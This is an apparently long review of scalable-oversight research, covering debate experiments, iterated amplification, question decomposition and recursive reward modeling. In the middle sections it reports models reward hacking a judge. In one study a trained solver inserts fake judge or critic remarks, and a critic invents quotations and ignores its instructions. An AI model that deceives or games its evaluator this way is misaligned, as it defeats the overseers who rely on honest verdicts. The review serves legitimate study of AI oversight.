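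Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a version of debate in which models could play every part. For example, a question might ask for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people in a story. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect answer is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them.

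Both debaters receive the story, the question, the rules and the answer they must defend. They reason in a private scratchpad, then write their opening arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each. The first debater quotes the ship telling its passengers that its masters will be displeased if they arrive damaged. A simple program compares the quotation with the story and marks it as verified. The second debater uses the same line to argue that only bounty hunters would care so much about the condition of their captives.

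In the second round, each debater has read the other's opening. The first debater points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and challenges its opponent to quote a passage that does. The opponent cannot, because the program would mark an invented quotation as unverified. After a third round, a judge that has never seen the story reads the transcript and picks an answer. It then judges the debate again with the debaters in the opposite order, because language models tend to favor a particular position.

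The judge could not have discovered alone that the bounty hunters were missing from the story, and a consultant defending the wrong answer would have had no reason to mention it. In the debate, one debater pointed it out because doing so helped their case.

This trial takes eight calls to a model, six for the speeches and two for the verdicts, so 400 questions would take 3,200 calls. Khan and colleagues used more calls for their main results, because they generated sixteen drafts of every speech and had another model choose the most persuasive. That comes to 96 drafts per debate, plus the calls needed to compare them. They still used off-the-shelf models and did no training.

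### Early results with human debaters

In the first studies, people played the debaters instead of language models. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, with short quotations as evidence. They recruited 194 online workers as judges and gave them 90 seconds per question, which was enough time to open the story but not to read it. Some judges were given only the story, some the story and the quotations, and some all three.

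Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that one round was too little, because the writers had not seen each other's arguments and so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading ones.

They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers added a rebuttal to each argument, and the researchers kept only the best 16 of 32 pilot judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 72.2 percent of the time with the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8 percent of the time without them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results showed none of the improvement that debate was supposed to bring.

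Michael and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, changed more of the design. The judge saw only the excerpts of the story that debaters chose to reveal. Debaters could answer each other over several rounds, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. Most of the debaters were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies. Debates were also about a third shorter, and on average they revealed only 3.5 percent of the story.

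This was the first clear success on a realistic task, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The researchers had also introduced consultancy partway through the experiment, so the participants in the two formats were not quite the same.

Replacing the human debaters with GPT-4 removed debate's advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates between copies of GPT-4 and 80 percent of consultations with it, which is not a detectable difference. One reason was that GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating its quotations and often failing to engage with its opponent's points. It was also a poor liar, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74 percent when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges in 40 percent of cases.

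A test with existing models can fail to show a benefit from debate because the models are not yet good enough at deception for the judge to need protection. This is a reasonable explanation of the GPT-4 result, but it could also be used to explain away almost any null result. A better test would make the debaters and consultants more persuasive and measure whether the judge's accuracy rose or fell.

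### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues ran that test. Their judges' accuracy, as a percentage of questions, was as follows.

| What the judge had | LLM judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

For comparison, an LLM judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5 percent of the time. Debate brought human judges close to the 89 percent that people scored on these hard questions when they could read the story.

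The results on persuasion matter more for the theory. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating more drafts of each speech and keeping the one most likely to persuade a judge. More persuasive debaters led judges to the right answer more often, while more persuasive consultants led them to it less often. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, and stronger debaters gained more from being right. The central claim of the 2018 debate proposal, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, predicts this pattern. Khan and colleagues called the result weak evidence, since choosing among sixteen drafts is far short of the perfect play the theory assumes. Their models had also already been trained in ways that discourage lying.

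The debates also relied heavily on the program that checked quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was correct, and the judge would have no way to find out. Debates about mathematics or physics would need another kind of evidence that a judge can trust.

A bigger objection is that hiding a text is an artificial way to create an expert. The engineer with the bridge report has the whole report on her desk, but she lacks the time to read it properly and doesn't know enough metallurgy to understand it. A hidden story resembles her lack of time, since the answer is written down and someone has to find it. It has little to do with her lack of metallurgy, because she could read the right page and still not understand it.

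Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. They think this suggests that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. The 2022 failures fit this reading, since those judges had some access to the story and benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

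Kenton, Siegel and others at DeepMind had already taken up the problem in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weak models judging strong ones and often with nothing hidden from the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. It is often fairer here to compare debate with the judge answering alone, and debate did not consistently do better than that. The clear success of Khan and colleagues was therefore limited to one kind of task.

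### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps even when no text is hidden from the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a program for a competitive coding problem or solved a visual logic puzzle. A copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model, which could see both the problem and the answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own answer and there was no critic.

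The experiment used five pairs of models. The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 points on three of them and made no difference on the other two. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies correct answers with how well it identifies wrong ones, and it can rise merely because the judge accepts fewer answers overall. Here, the judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting noticeably more right ones, so the improvement was real. This matters for training because a model learns to give wrong answers if the judge accepts them.

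A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge then checked its claims. An earlier write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example of a critic helping. A program had to construct a tree (a branching structure of connected points) in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a requested total. The program refused a request only if the total was smaller than the number of points. The critic replied that the true minimum is higher. With three points, the total has to be at least five, so the program would wrongly accept a request for three. Without the critic, the judge tried the problem's sample cases and approved the program, but with the critic it worked through the three-point case and rejected it.

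In the second example, the critic correctly noticed that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote in the row for zero that the program handled this case separately, although the program contained no instruction to do so. The judge then dismissed the criticism with high confidence.

This second kind of failure was common in the pairs that did not benefit. The judges in these pairs had verified the answer themselves in 82 percent of their correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31 percent in debate. When a critic was present, these weak judges tended to summarize the disagreement instead of looking at the program.

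Showing a judge both sides' rebuttals, in addition to the answer and one criticism, made no measurable difference to its performance. Elasky and colleagues suggest that when nobody is training the models, a single independent critique may be a substitute for debate that uses fewer resources.

But this was hardly debate as proposed in 2018. The critic could agree with the proposer and wasn't rewarded for winning, so it acted more like a second examiner than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because forcing a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. This makes their baseline fairer. The experiment shows that a good independent check helps a judge who is willing to use it, which most people would have expected, but it doesn't test whether competition between the speakers keeps them honest.

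The results also came from only five pairs, and the wording of prompts had a large effect. On the coding task, one pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt, although it remained significant.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, testing whether debate could correct beliefs that people already held. They wrote a hundred pairs of statements about scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose which of two statements they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken belief.

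People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, which is still too low for a supervisor. In consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. The result is useful because the debaters knew more about the subject than the judges did, rather than having access to a hidden text. The study's 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so each comparison rests on a much smaller group.

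Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Models gained less than people did from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the decline was not quite statistically significant. In most of the settings the researchers tried, models did not benefit as people did. Comparing models with people is difficult partly because these two models were already right about 85 percent of the time before reading anything, so they had less room to improve and could more easily be misled into wrong answers.

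Groups of human judges did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, weighting some votes more than others, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The same methods produced no significant improvement with groups of models, even when the groups were larger. This is a problem for debate training, which would rely on an automated judge for most of its verdicts.

### Training models to debate

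The experiments with prompted models cannot show what debate does as a training method. They show how a model argues now, but provide little evidence about what it would learn to do after thousands of debates before a judge with exploitable weaknesses. Choosing the best of sixteen drafts is closer to training, but it can only find arguments the model might have produced anyway.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to argue over QuALITY stories and reported that this made judges more accurate. They divided the questions by difficulty to see whether debate helped only with easy ones. On hard questions, judges were right 65.7 percent of the time after a debate and 56.7 percent after a consultation with one trained consultant. On easy questions the figures were 82.5 and 73.5 percent, the same nine-point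 advantage.

Arnesen and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant for each answer but the two never respond to each other. Judges were right 82.2 percent of the time on easy questions and 62.0 percent on hard ones. Nearly all of debate's benefit on easy questions therefore came from hearing both sides, though letting the two sides respond to each other may have added a few points on hard ones. Debates with one turn also worked as well as debates with two, which again suggests that the exchange mattered less than one would expect from the theory.

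The most demanding test so far is DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an LLM judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems had known answers, but the researchers used these only for measurement. They hid only the models' private reasoning from the judge.

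In the baseline, Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her answer was right. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who read the solution and wrote a criticism before the judge decided. The researchers sampled the judge eight times for each game. If six of the eight verdicts favored Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Both roles contributed to training the shared model. A third run rewarded Alice for matching the true answer and showed roughly how well the model could do with perfect supervision.

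Without Bob, Alice learned to deceive the judge. Her reward kept rising, while her accuracy improved early on and then fell. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or from a critic who was not there. The judge's explanations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly accepted claims she had not justified.

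With Bob present, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on a judge and training on the truth, but the whole gap was less than five percentage points, so the improvement was about two points.

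Kenton and colleagues regard the stability as more important than the two points, with good reason. A developer who has the true answers can stop the baseline run at its peak. On a task without known answers, nobody can see the peak, and the rising reward makes training appear to be going well. A method that levels off instead of collapsing is much safer then.

### The critic hacks the judge too

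The DeepMind result depended on keeping Bob's criticisms short. In early runs without a limit, they grew longer because the judge favored length, and Bob soon won almost every game. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalizing criticisms that exceeded a limit, which ranged from 50 to 150 words across runs. They did not limit the length of Bob's private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players.

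Bob found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but even with the limit he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used capital letters and bold type to insist that her errors were catastrophic. One version instructed him to confirm correct solutions and criticize only serious flaws, but he learned to ignore those instructions because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob routinely invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question.

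Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this matters less than it seems. After training, developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard everything Bob had learned to say. They compare Bob to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case available whether or not the client is guilty. In their view, it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as the pressure he creates makes Alice's solutions correct.

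This is a more modest idea of debate than the one from 2018, which relied on lies being harder to maintain than to refute. In DeepMind's main experiment, Bob spoke last, so nobody could refute him. Giving Alice a reply made no difference with the ordinary judge, but it helped considerably with the weakened one, whose verdicts stayed accurate for longer. But Alice's replies also came to rely on capital letters and accusations. The extra round improved her first answers but did not make the argument more honest.

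The word limit may also protect Alice from some of the best criticisms, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain and Bob cannot win by finding an error he can't explain. The limit would also be harder to set for a task without known answers. A developer could still notice if Bob won nearly every game, but if he won half of them, the developer would have trouble telling whether his winning arguments were valid or misleading.

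It is also unclear whether the judge can learn from a truthful critic. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob. Bob learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately, but made slow progress when they instead rewarded convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The difficulty of convincing this judge may limit how much the results improve with better critics.

Wells and others ran a similar experiment in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, from the Qwen family, to propose and criticize solutions to mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and hacking of the judge got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference between the two experiments' results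 to the problems, most of which the model could solve before training began. They think this led Wells and others to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. In both experiments the proposer improved while the critic misled the judge, but the results differ on whether debate makes the judge more reliable. Because the models, problems and limits also differed, it is hard to say why.

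It is also unsettled whether the critic has to be trained. Gould and others (2026) imitated training by selecting the best of many drafts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but improving the critic through self-play added little. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, training Alice with a fixed critic was no better than training her without one. If fixed critics do work, competition matters less in debate than its inventors believed.

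### What easy testing bought

The experiments built on one another, which would have been difficult if each had taken a year and a laboratory's budget. Researchers could publish a null result, and it gave the next group a reason to change the design, so the research continued. Parrish and colleagues, for example, followed their first null result with a second study within months.

Because experiments are cheap, researchers can also keep adjusting a debate until it works. They can change the number of rounds, the length of speeches, the instructions to the judge, what the judge is allowed to see, and whether the critic is allowed to agree. Several of the positive results depend on such choices, as the word limits and the halved gain under a simpler prompt show. Researchers have published enough failures that selective reporting is unlikely to explain all the successes. But a version of debate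 adjusted to work on mathematics problems may need adjusting again for other tasks, and so far researchers have relied on known answers to check whether their adjustments worked.

DeepMind's experiment required training all the parameters of a large model with a proprietary method. Debate also needed more training steps than the baseline, because the learning rate had to be four times lower and only half of each batch trained Alice. Few university groups could repeat the experiment. But by then researchers had spent four years learning how judges fail and which baselines to use, mostly by prompting models or paying people to argue. This made such a large test easier to design and probably easier to justify.

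None of these studies shows that debate would keep a highly capable system honest. The debates were short and the questions had definite answers, which left little room for obfuscated arguments. In DeepMind's study, the judge came from the same family as the model it supervised, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if the reasoning was bad. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to tasks without verifiable answers the most critical open question. Those are the tasks for which a developer would need debate, since a developer who had the true answers could train on them instead.

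## Testing iterated amplification with and without its training loop

Off-the-shelf models can carry out the amplification step, which is half of iterated amplification. A researcher prompts one copy of a model to split a question into parts, gives each part to a fresh copy, and has another copy combine the answers. If the combined answers are correct more often than a single copy's, amplification has worked on those questions. Like a prompted debate, the test requires no training.

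A prompt can't show what happens in the distillation step or when the cycle repeats. Suppose a model judges 70 percent of bridge reports correctly, and an engineer working with several copies of it judges 80 percent correctly. The next model has to keep most of that gain when it answers alone, and the engineer working with copies of that model has to do better again. Good behavior also has to last through each round, so if the first model reports its uncertainty, the fifth should too. In the version of amplification that Hubinger describes, the human guards against losing good behavior by inspecting the model, with help from copies of it, whenever training changes it.

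A full test would therefore need several rounds of training, an overseer who decides how to split each question, and tasks too hard for the first model. The researchers would have to know the right answers to measure progress, but keep them out of the training. They would also need a very broad set of training questions, because Christiano and colleagues point out that it has to cover every subquestion the overseer might ask. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments come closest to a full test because they ran the complete cycle, although on puzzles and with no person involved.

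### The 2018 puzzles

Christiano and colleagues trained small networks on five kinds of puzzle. One can be pictured as 64 lockers, each containing a note with the number of a locker. The model has to work out which locker you reach if you start at locker 7 and follow 40 notes. A short program stood in for the human overseer. It queried a copy of the model for the locker 20 notes on from locker 7. If the answer was 31, it queried for the locker 20 notes on from locker 31 and used the result as the final answer. The program could also look up any single note itself. The other puzzles included finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables.

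The model learned only from answers that its own copies produced with H′, the network that imitates the overseer, and was never given the correct answers to the full questions. Christiano and colleagues also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers for comparison. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, though it took about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

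This was an achievement, because the training could easily have been unstable. The model's training target changed whenever the model did, and there was no outside score to correct the model if it went wrong. Accuracy still fell slightly with depth, because the team needed two correct answers about 20 notes each to answer a 40-note question, and the model that imitated the team was always a little worse than the team.

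Because a program split the questions, the experiments could not test factored cognition. They also give almost no evidence about whether training preserves good behavior, because a network that follows notes between lockers can make mistakes but has no opportunity to hide them or flatter anyone.

### People who see one step at a time

In 2020 William Saunders and others at Ought tested the human side of the proposal by having people evaluate arguments in pieces, with each judge seeing only one step. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

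This is discouraging for factored cognition but does not refute it. The arguments may not have split cleanly into parts, or the judges may have needed more practice. Telling these explanations apart would have taken many more people and arguments. Language models make such tests easier because a researcher can start a fresh copy for every step.

### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the most realistic training experiment, which OpenAI ran. Christiano and Leike managed the team, and the paper presents the method as a form of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling.

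The task was to summarize a novel. A program cut the book into passages, about 200 on average, and a version of GPT-3 summarized each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize, and the process repeated until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written. When judging a summary of other summaries, they compared it only with the summaries it was based on, never with the book. This saved them time, since reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average.

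Wu and colleagues tested the result on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15 percent scored 5. The people's summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events.

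Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained the mistakes from all the levels below. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model was given only a short passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person checking the next level up would have had no reason to doubt that summary.

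Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up gradually, such as a growing resentment that shows only in small details. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is lost before anyone can piece it together. The forty slightly optimistic estimates in the engineer's report would be hard to catch for the same reason.

Training on the upper levels brought no benefit. A model trained only on the opening passages and the first summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on whole books, and the last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues could not fully explain this and did not rule out a bug. But they found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the lower-level summaries were incoherent, which weakened the training signal toward the top. Each round of training also changed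 the lower-level summaries, so the model was always working from material unlike what it had trained on.

Wu and colleagues left out the distillation step, which would have trained a model to go straight from a book to its summary, because their models could read only about 1,500 words at a time. Later models can read a whole novel at once, which removes this obstacle but also much of the reason for splitting the novel into parts.

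### Splitting questions by prompt

Ought returned to decomposition with language models in place of people. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a developer writes a program that calls a model many times, finds the step where it goes wrong, and splits that step into smaller ones. Ought applied the procedure to questions that users of Elicit, its research assistant, might ask about scientific papers.

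One question was whether a clinical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Elicit's existing method found the most relevant paragraph and answered from that. The new program asked about every paragraph separately and combined the answers, among other steps. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 percent on whether there was a placebo and from 25 to 65 percent on describing it, although the test for descriptions covered only 20 trials. On 100 questions about language-processing research, accuracy rose from 38 to 69 percent.

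These gains are large, but they are weak evidence for factored cognition. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" correctly identified whether there was a placebo 94 percent of the time. The program also had a branch that reasoned more like a researcher, listing the groups in the trial and asking whether any had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. On the language-processing questions, 14 of the 31 points came from adding worked examples to the prompt. Reppert and colleagues say their programs helped mostly by making better use of long texts, so much of the improvement came from reading more of the paper rather than from dividing up hard thinking.

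The developers also had the correct answers while revising the programs. An overseer whose task is beyond human ability wouldn't have those answers, and so wouldn't know which step had failed. Reppert and colleagues also did no distillation, which they list as future work that would make complex programs cheaper to run.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately how it reached its answer. They compared three kinds of prompt. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step before answering. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them in a single text. Factored decomposition is closest to amplification because separate copies of the model answer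 the subquestions. For example, one question was whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, and the copy that counts Guster's members never sees that question.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions, 1,200 in all.

| Measure (percent, or percentage points for the last row) | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
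| Correct answers | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Final answers that changed when the reasoning contained inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a bias, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition made the model depend more on its stated reasoning and made it harder to mislead, because a copy of the model that never sees the user's suggestion can't be swayed by it. This supports part of the safety case for amplification, which relies on each piece of work being independent of pressure from the whole task.

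A team of copies that each saw part of the question was less accurate than one copy that saw all of it. The more relevant comparison for amplification is with a model that answers at once, without writing out its reasoning, because that is how the model being trained is supposed to answer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model examples and had it answer at once, it was right 79.7 percent of the time, about two points less than the factored team. Amplification needs only a small gain per round. But they did not train a model on the team's answers, so it remains unknown whether the gain would grow over further rounds.

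### How errors add up

A tree of questions can fail even when every part is reliable. Suppose the bridge report's conclusion depends on every one of 128 facts. The engineer splits her question in two, then splits each half in two, and has 128 small questions after seven rounds. Copies of the model answer each one correctly 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and she combines the answers perfectly, the probability that her conclusion has a sound basis is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 percent. If each of the 127 combining steps also goes wrong 1 percent of the time, the probability falls to about 8 percent.

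Combining the subanswers may well be the less reliable part. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ofir Press and others in which a model that had answered every subquestion correctly still got the full question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

In a debate over the same 128 facts, as in the one about counting primes, Bob points at each step to the half that contains the flaw, so only one fact is left after seven steps. If the judge handles each step correctly 99 percent of the time, the verdict is right with probability 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent.

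That figure assumes that Bob knows where the flaw is. If he can find it in only half the flawed reports, and the judge accepts the rest, the judge catches about 47 percent of the flawed reports. Debate moves the work of checking 128 facts from the judge's side to Bob, and relies on training to make him good at it. The comparison therefore favors debate only on questions where a model can learn to find the flaw.

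The independence assumption matters far more for the tree than for the debate. If the tree's 128 answers tend to go wrong on the same few reports, all of them could be right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, every report could contain at least one. For the debate's seven steps, the range is only 93 to 99 percent. Zhang and colleagues show how to do such calculations without assuming independence when a person questions a model about a claim. The chances still multiply, provided that each step's reliability holds whatever happened in earlier steps. They also point out that every added check makes a false claim less likely to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

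The tree can be made more reliable by having three copies answer each small question and taking the majority answer. A wrong answer then gets through only when at least two copies err, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time if their errors are independent. This raises the chance that all 128 answers are right from 28 to 96 percent, but takes three times as much computation.

Copies of the same model rarely err independently, though. If half of the errors come from questions that every copy gets wrong, majority voting raises the figure only to about 52 percent. Every copy would probably get the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* wrong, since any copy that read it alone would be likely to think of marriage. Training would make such errors worse, because a new model can ignore scattered mistakes in its training data but will learn consistent ones.

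Checking answers against each other can do better than voting. In the 2018 puzzle about shortest routes, the overseer program got two suggestions for the next stop, tested whether each was directly connected to the current position, and preferred the one that led closer to the destination. A bad suggestion therefore did little harm. Such checking works when recognizing a wrong answer is easier than avoiding one.

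Many tasks also tolerate some errors. A book summary built from 200 passages is still useful if a few are wrong, as the ratings of 5 and 6 show. The 28 percent applies to tasks where one error ruins the result, such as proving a theorem or checking that a bridge is safe.

### Did amplification return under another name?

Few experiments have been called amplification, but some of its components have become common in AI. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which resembles the amplification step. Developers then train new models on their output, which resembles the distillation step. Some systems also have one agent delegate to others, like the engineer with her assistants.

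The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) draws the comparison explicitly in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He starts with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program. Its network could immediately suggest good moves for a board position. A search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, and so played much better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and far better than any person with it.

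Ord suggests that a company could do the same with a language model, using long reasoning in place of search. The company would train a new model to give the final answers without the reasoning, then have that model reason at length to produce better answers for training the next one. He credits Christiano, working on AI safety, and another group, working on games, with discovering the idea independently. He is not sure it would work for language models. It might level off quickly, require ever larger models, or work only in areas such as mathematics and programming. Ord discusses it mainly as a risk, since a company could use it to improve its models rapidly without anyone outside knowing.

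Something close to this cycle works on a small scale. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave a small model 1,000 planning problems in each of three areas, such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A program checked the plans and kept the valid ones, and the researchers trained the next generation on those plans and the reasoning that had led to them. After five generations, the number of solved problems had roughly tripled in two areas and increased fivefold in the third. The researchers trained and tested the models on the same problems, but later generations also found much longer plans, so the models had learned more than a few tricks.

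This differs from iterated amplification in two ways. The smaller difference is that the models learned to reproduce the reasoning along with the answer, and later generations reasoned at about the same length as before. In amplification, the new model learns only the answer. Ordinary distillation of reasoning models also trains on the reasoning. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), a smaller model trained on a larger one's reasoning can inherit its habit of reasoning for longer than necessary.

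The larger difference is the standard used to judge answers during training. AlphaGo Zero used the rules of Go, and Corrêa and colleagues used a program that could check any plan. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues described their method as very similar to AlphaZero's, except that it had no external objective. Its standard for a good answer came from how the human split the question and combined the parts. Without a human in that role, the cycle works only on tasks where something else can check the answers, and scalable oversight is concerned with tasks that have no such check. Reasoning models therefore look more like descendants of AlphaGo Zero than of iterated amplification.

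Multi-agent systems are closer in form to the proposal than a chain of thought, which is one continuous text. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats these systems as an extension of the methods that let a single model think for longer. A lead agent writes instructions for other agents, each works on its own part, and the lead agent combines the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that one wrong step early in a chain of thought spoils everything after it, with no way to recover. Anthropic's experiment showed that a misleading hint can also affect the whole chain.

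The lead agent takes the engineer's place, but it is a model, and the system can be useful even if nobody trusts that model. That alone would not disqualify it, since H′ also stood in for the human in the 2018 design. But H′ learned by imitating the overseer. A lead agent trained on whether it completes its tasks can learn any way of dividing the work that succeeds, including ways a careful person would reject.

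None of these methods comes with an argument that good behavior survives from one generation to the next. Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on the valid plans is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for valid plans and zero for the rest. When users select outputs by choosing which to publish, nobody has written that reward down. The researchers warn that this unwritten reward could conflict with the model's safety training, and that any bias in the selection might accumulate over generations.

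Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, measured how repeated training changes a model's character. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, contempt for people or a belief in luck, and trained each generation on text from the one before. When every generation started again from the original model and imitated that text, the traits mostly stayed level or faded. In one series of 270 runs that used documents instead of conversations, the trait grew stronger in only 12. The traits often grew stronger when the researchers kept training the same model to prefer its own recent outputs.

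This is only partly reassuring for amplification. A process that lets sycophancy fade might also let honesty fade, and small changes in the data made a large difference. In one setting, a belief in luck grew over the generations when there were 24 initial examples, but almost vanished by the sixth generation when there were 26. Larger amounts of data could keep a trait steady for 20 generations. Roe and colleagues did not use an overseer or split questions, so they did not test whether a trusted person at each round would keep the good traits and remove the bad ones.

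## Testing recursive reward modeling through AI critics and judges

Recursive reward modeling uses each trained system to help people evaluate the next one, and nobody had tried this when DeepMind published the proposal in 2018. Leike and colleagues called it a research direction and warned that it was not guaranteed to work. Their experimental results came from earlier work on Atari games by Borja Ibarz and others, which did not use agents to help people with evaluation.

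In that work, a reward model trained on people's preferences tracked the real game score well in some games, such as Beamrider and Q*bert, and badly in others, such as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. This is a problem for recursive reward modeling, whose safety argument works by induction and so needs the first agent to be sound. Leike and colleagues described their direction as "shovel-ready" for experiments. That was true of ordinary reward modeling, because a researcher could hide a game's score from the training algorithm, use it to simulate human feedback, and then check the trained agent against it. Recursive reward modeling had no convenient equivalent of the hidden score.

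### Why one layer of help is easier to test than two

A researcher can test one level of AI assistance by giving flawed work to two groups of people. One group looks for the flaws unaided, and the other also reads a model's comments. If the researcher knows where the flaws are, counting how many each group finds is enough to tell whether the comments help. An off-the-shelf model can write the comments, so the test may not require training one.

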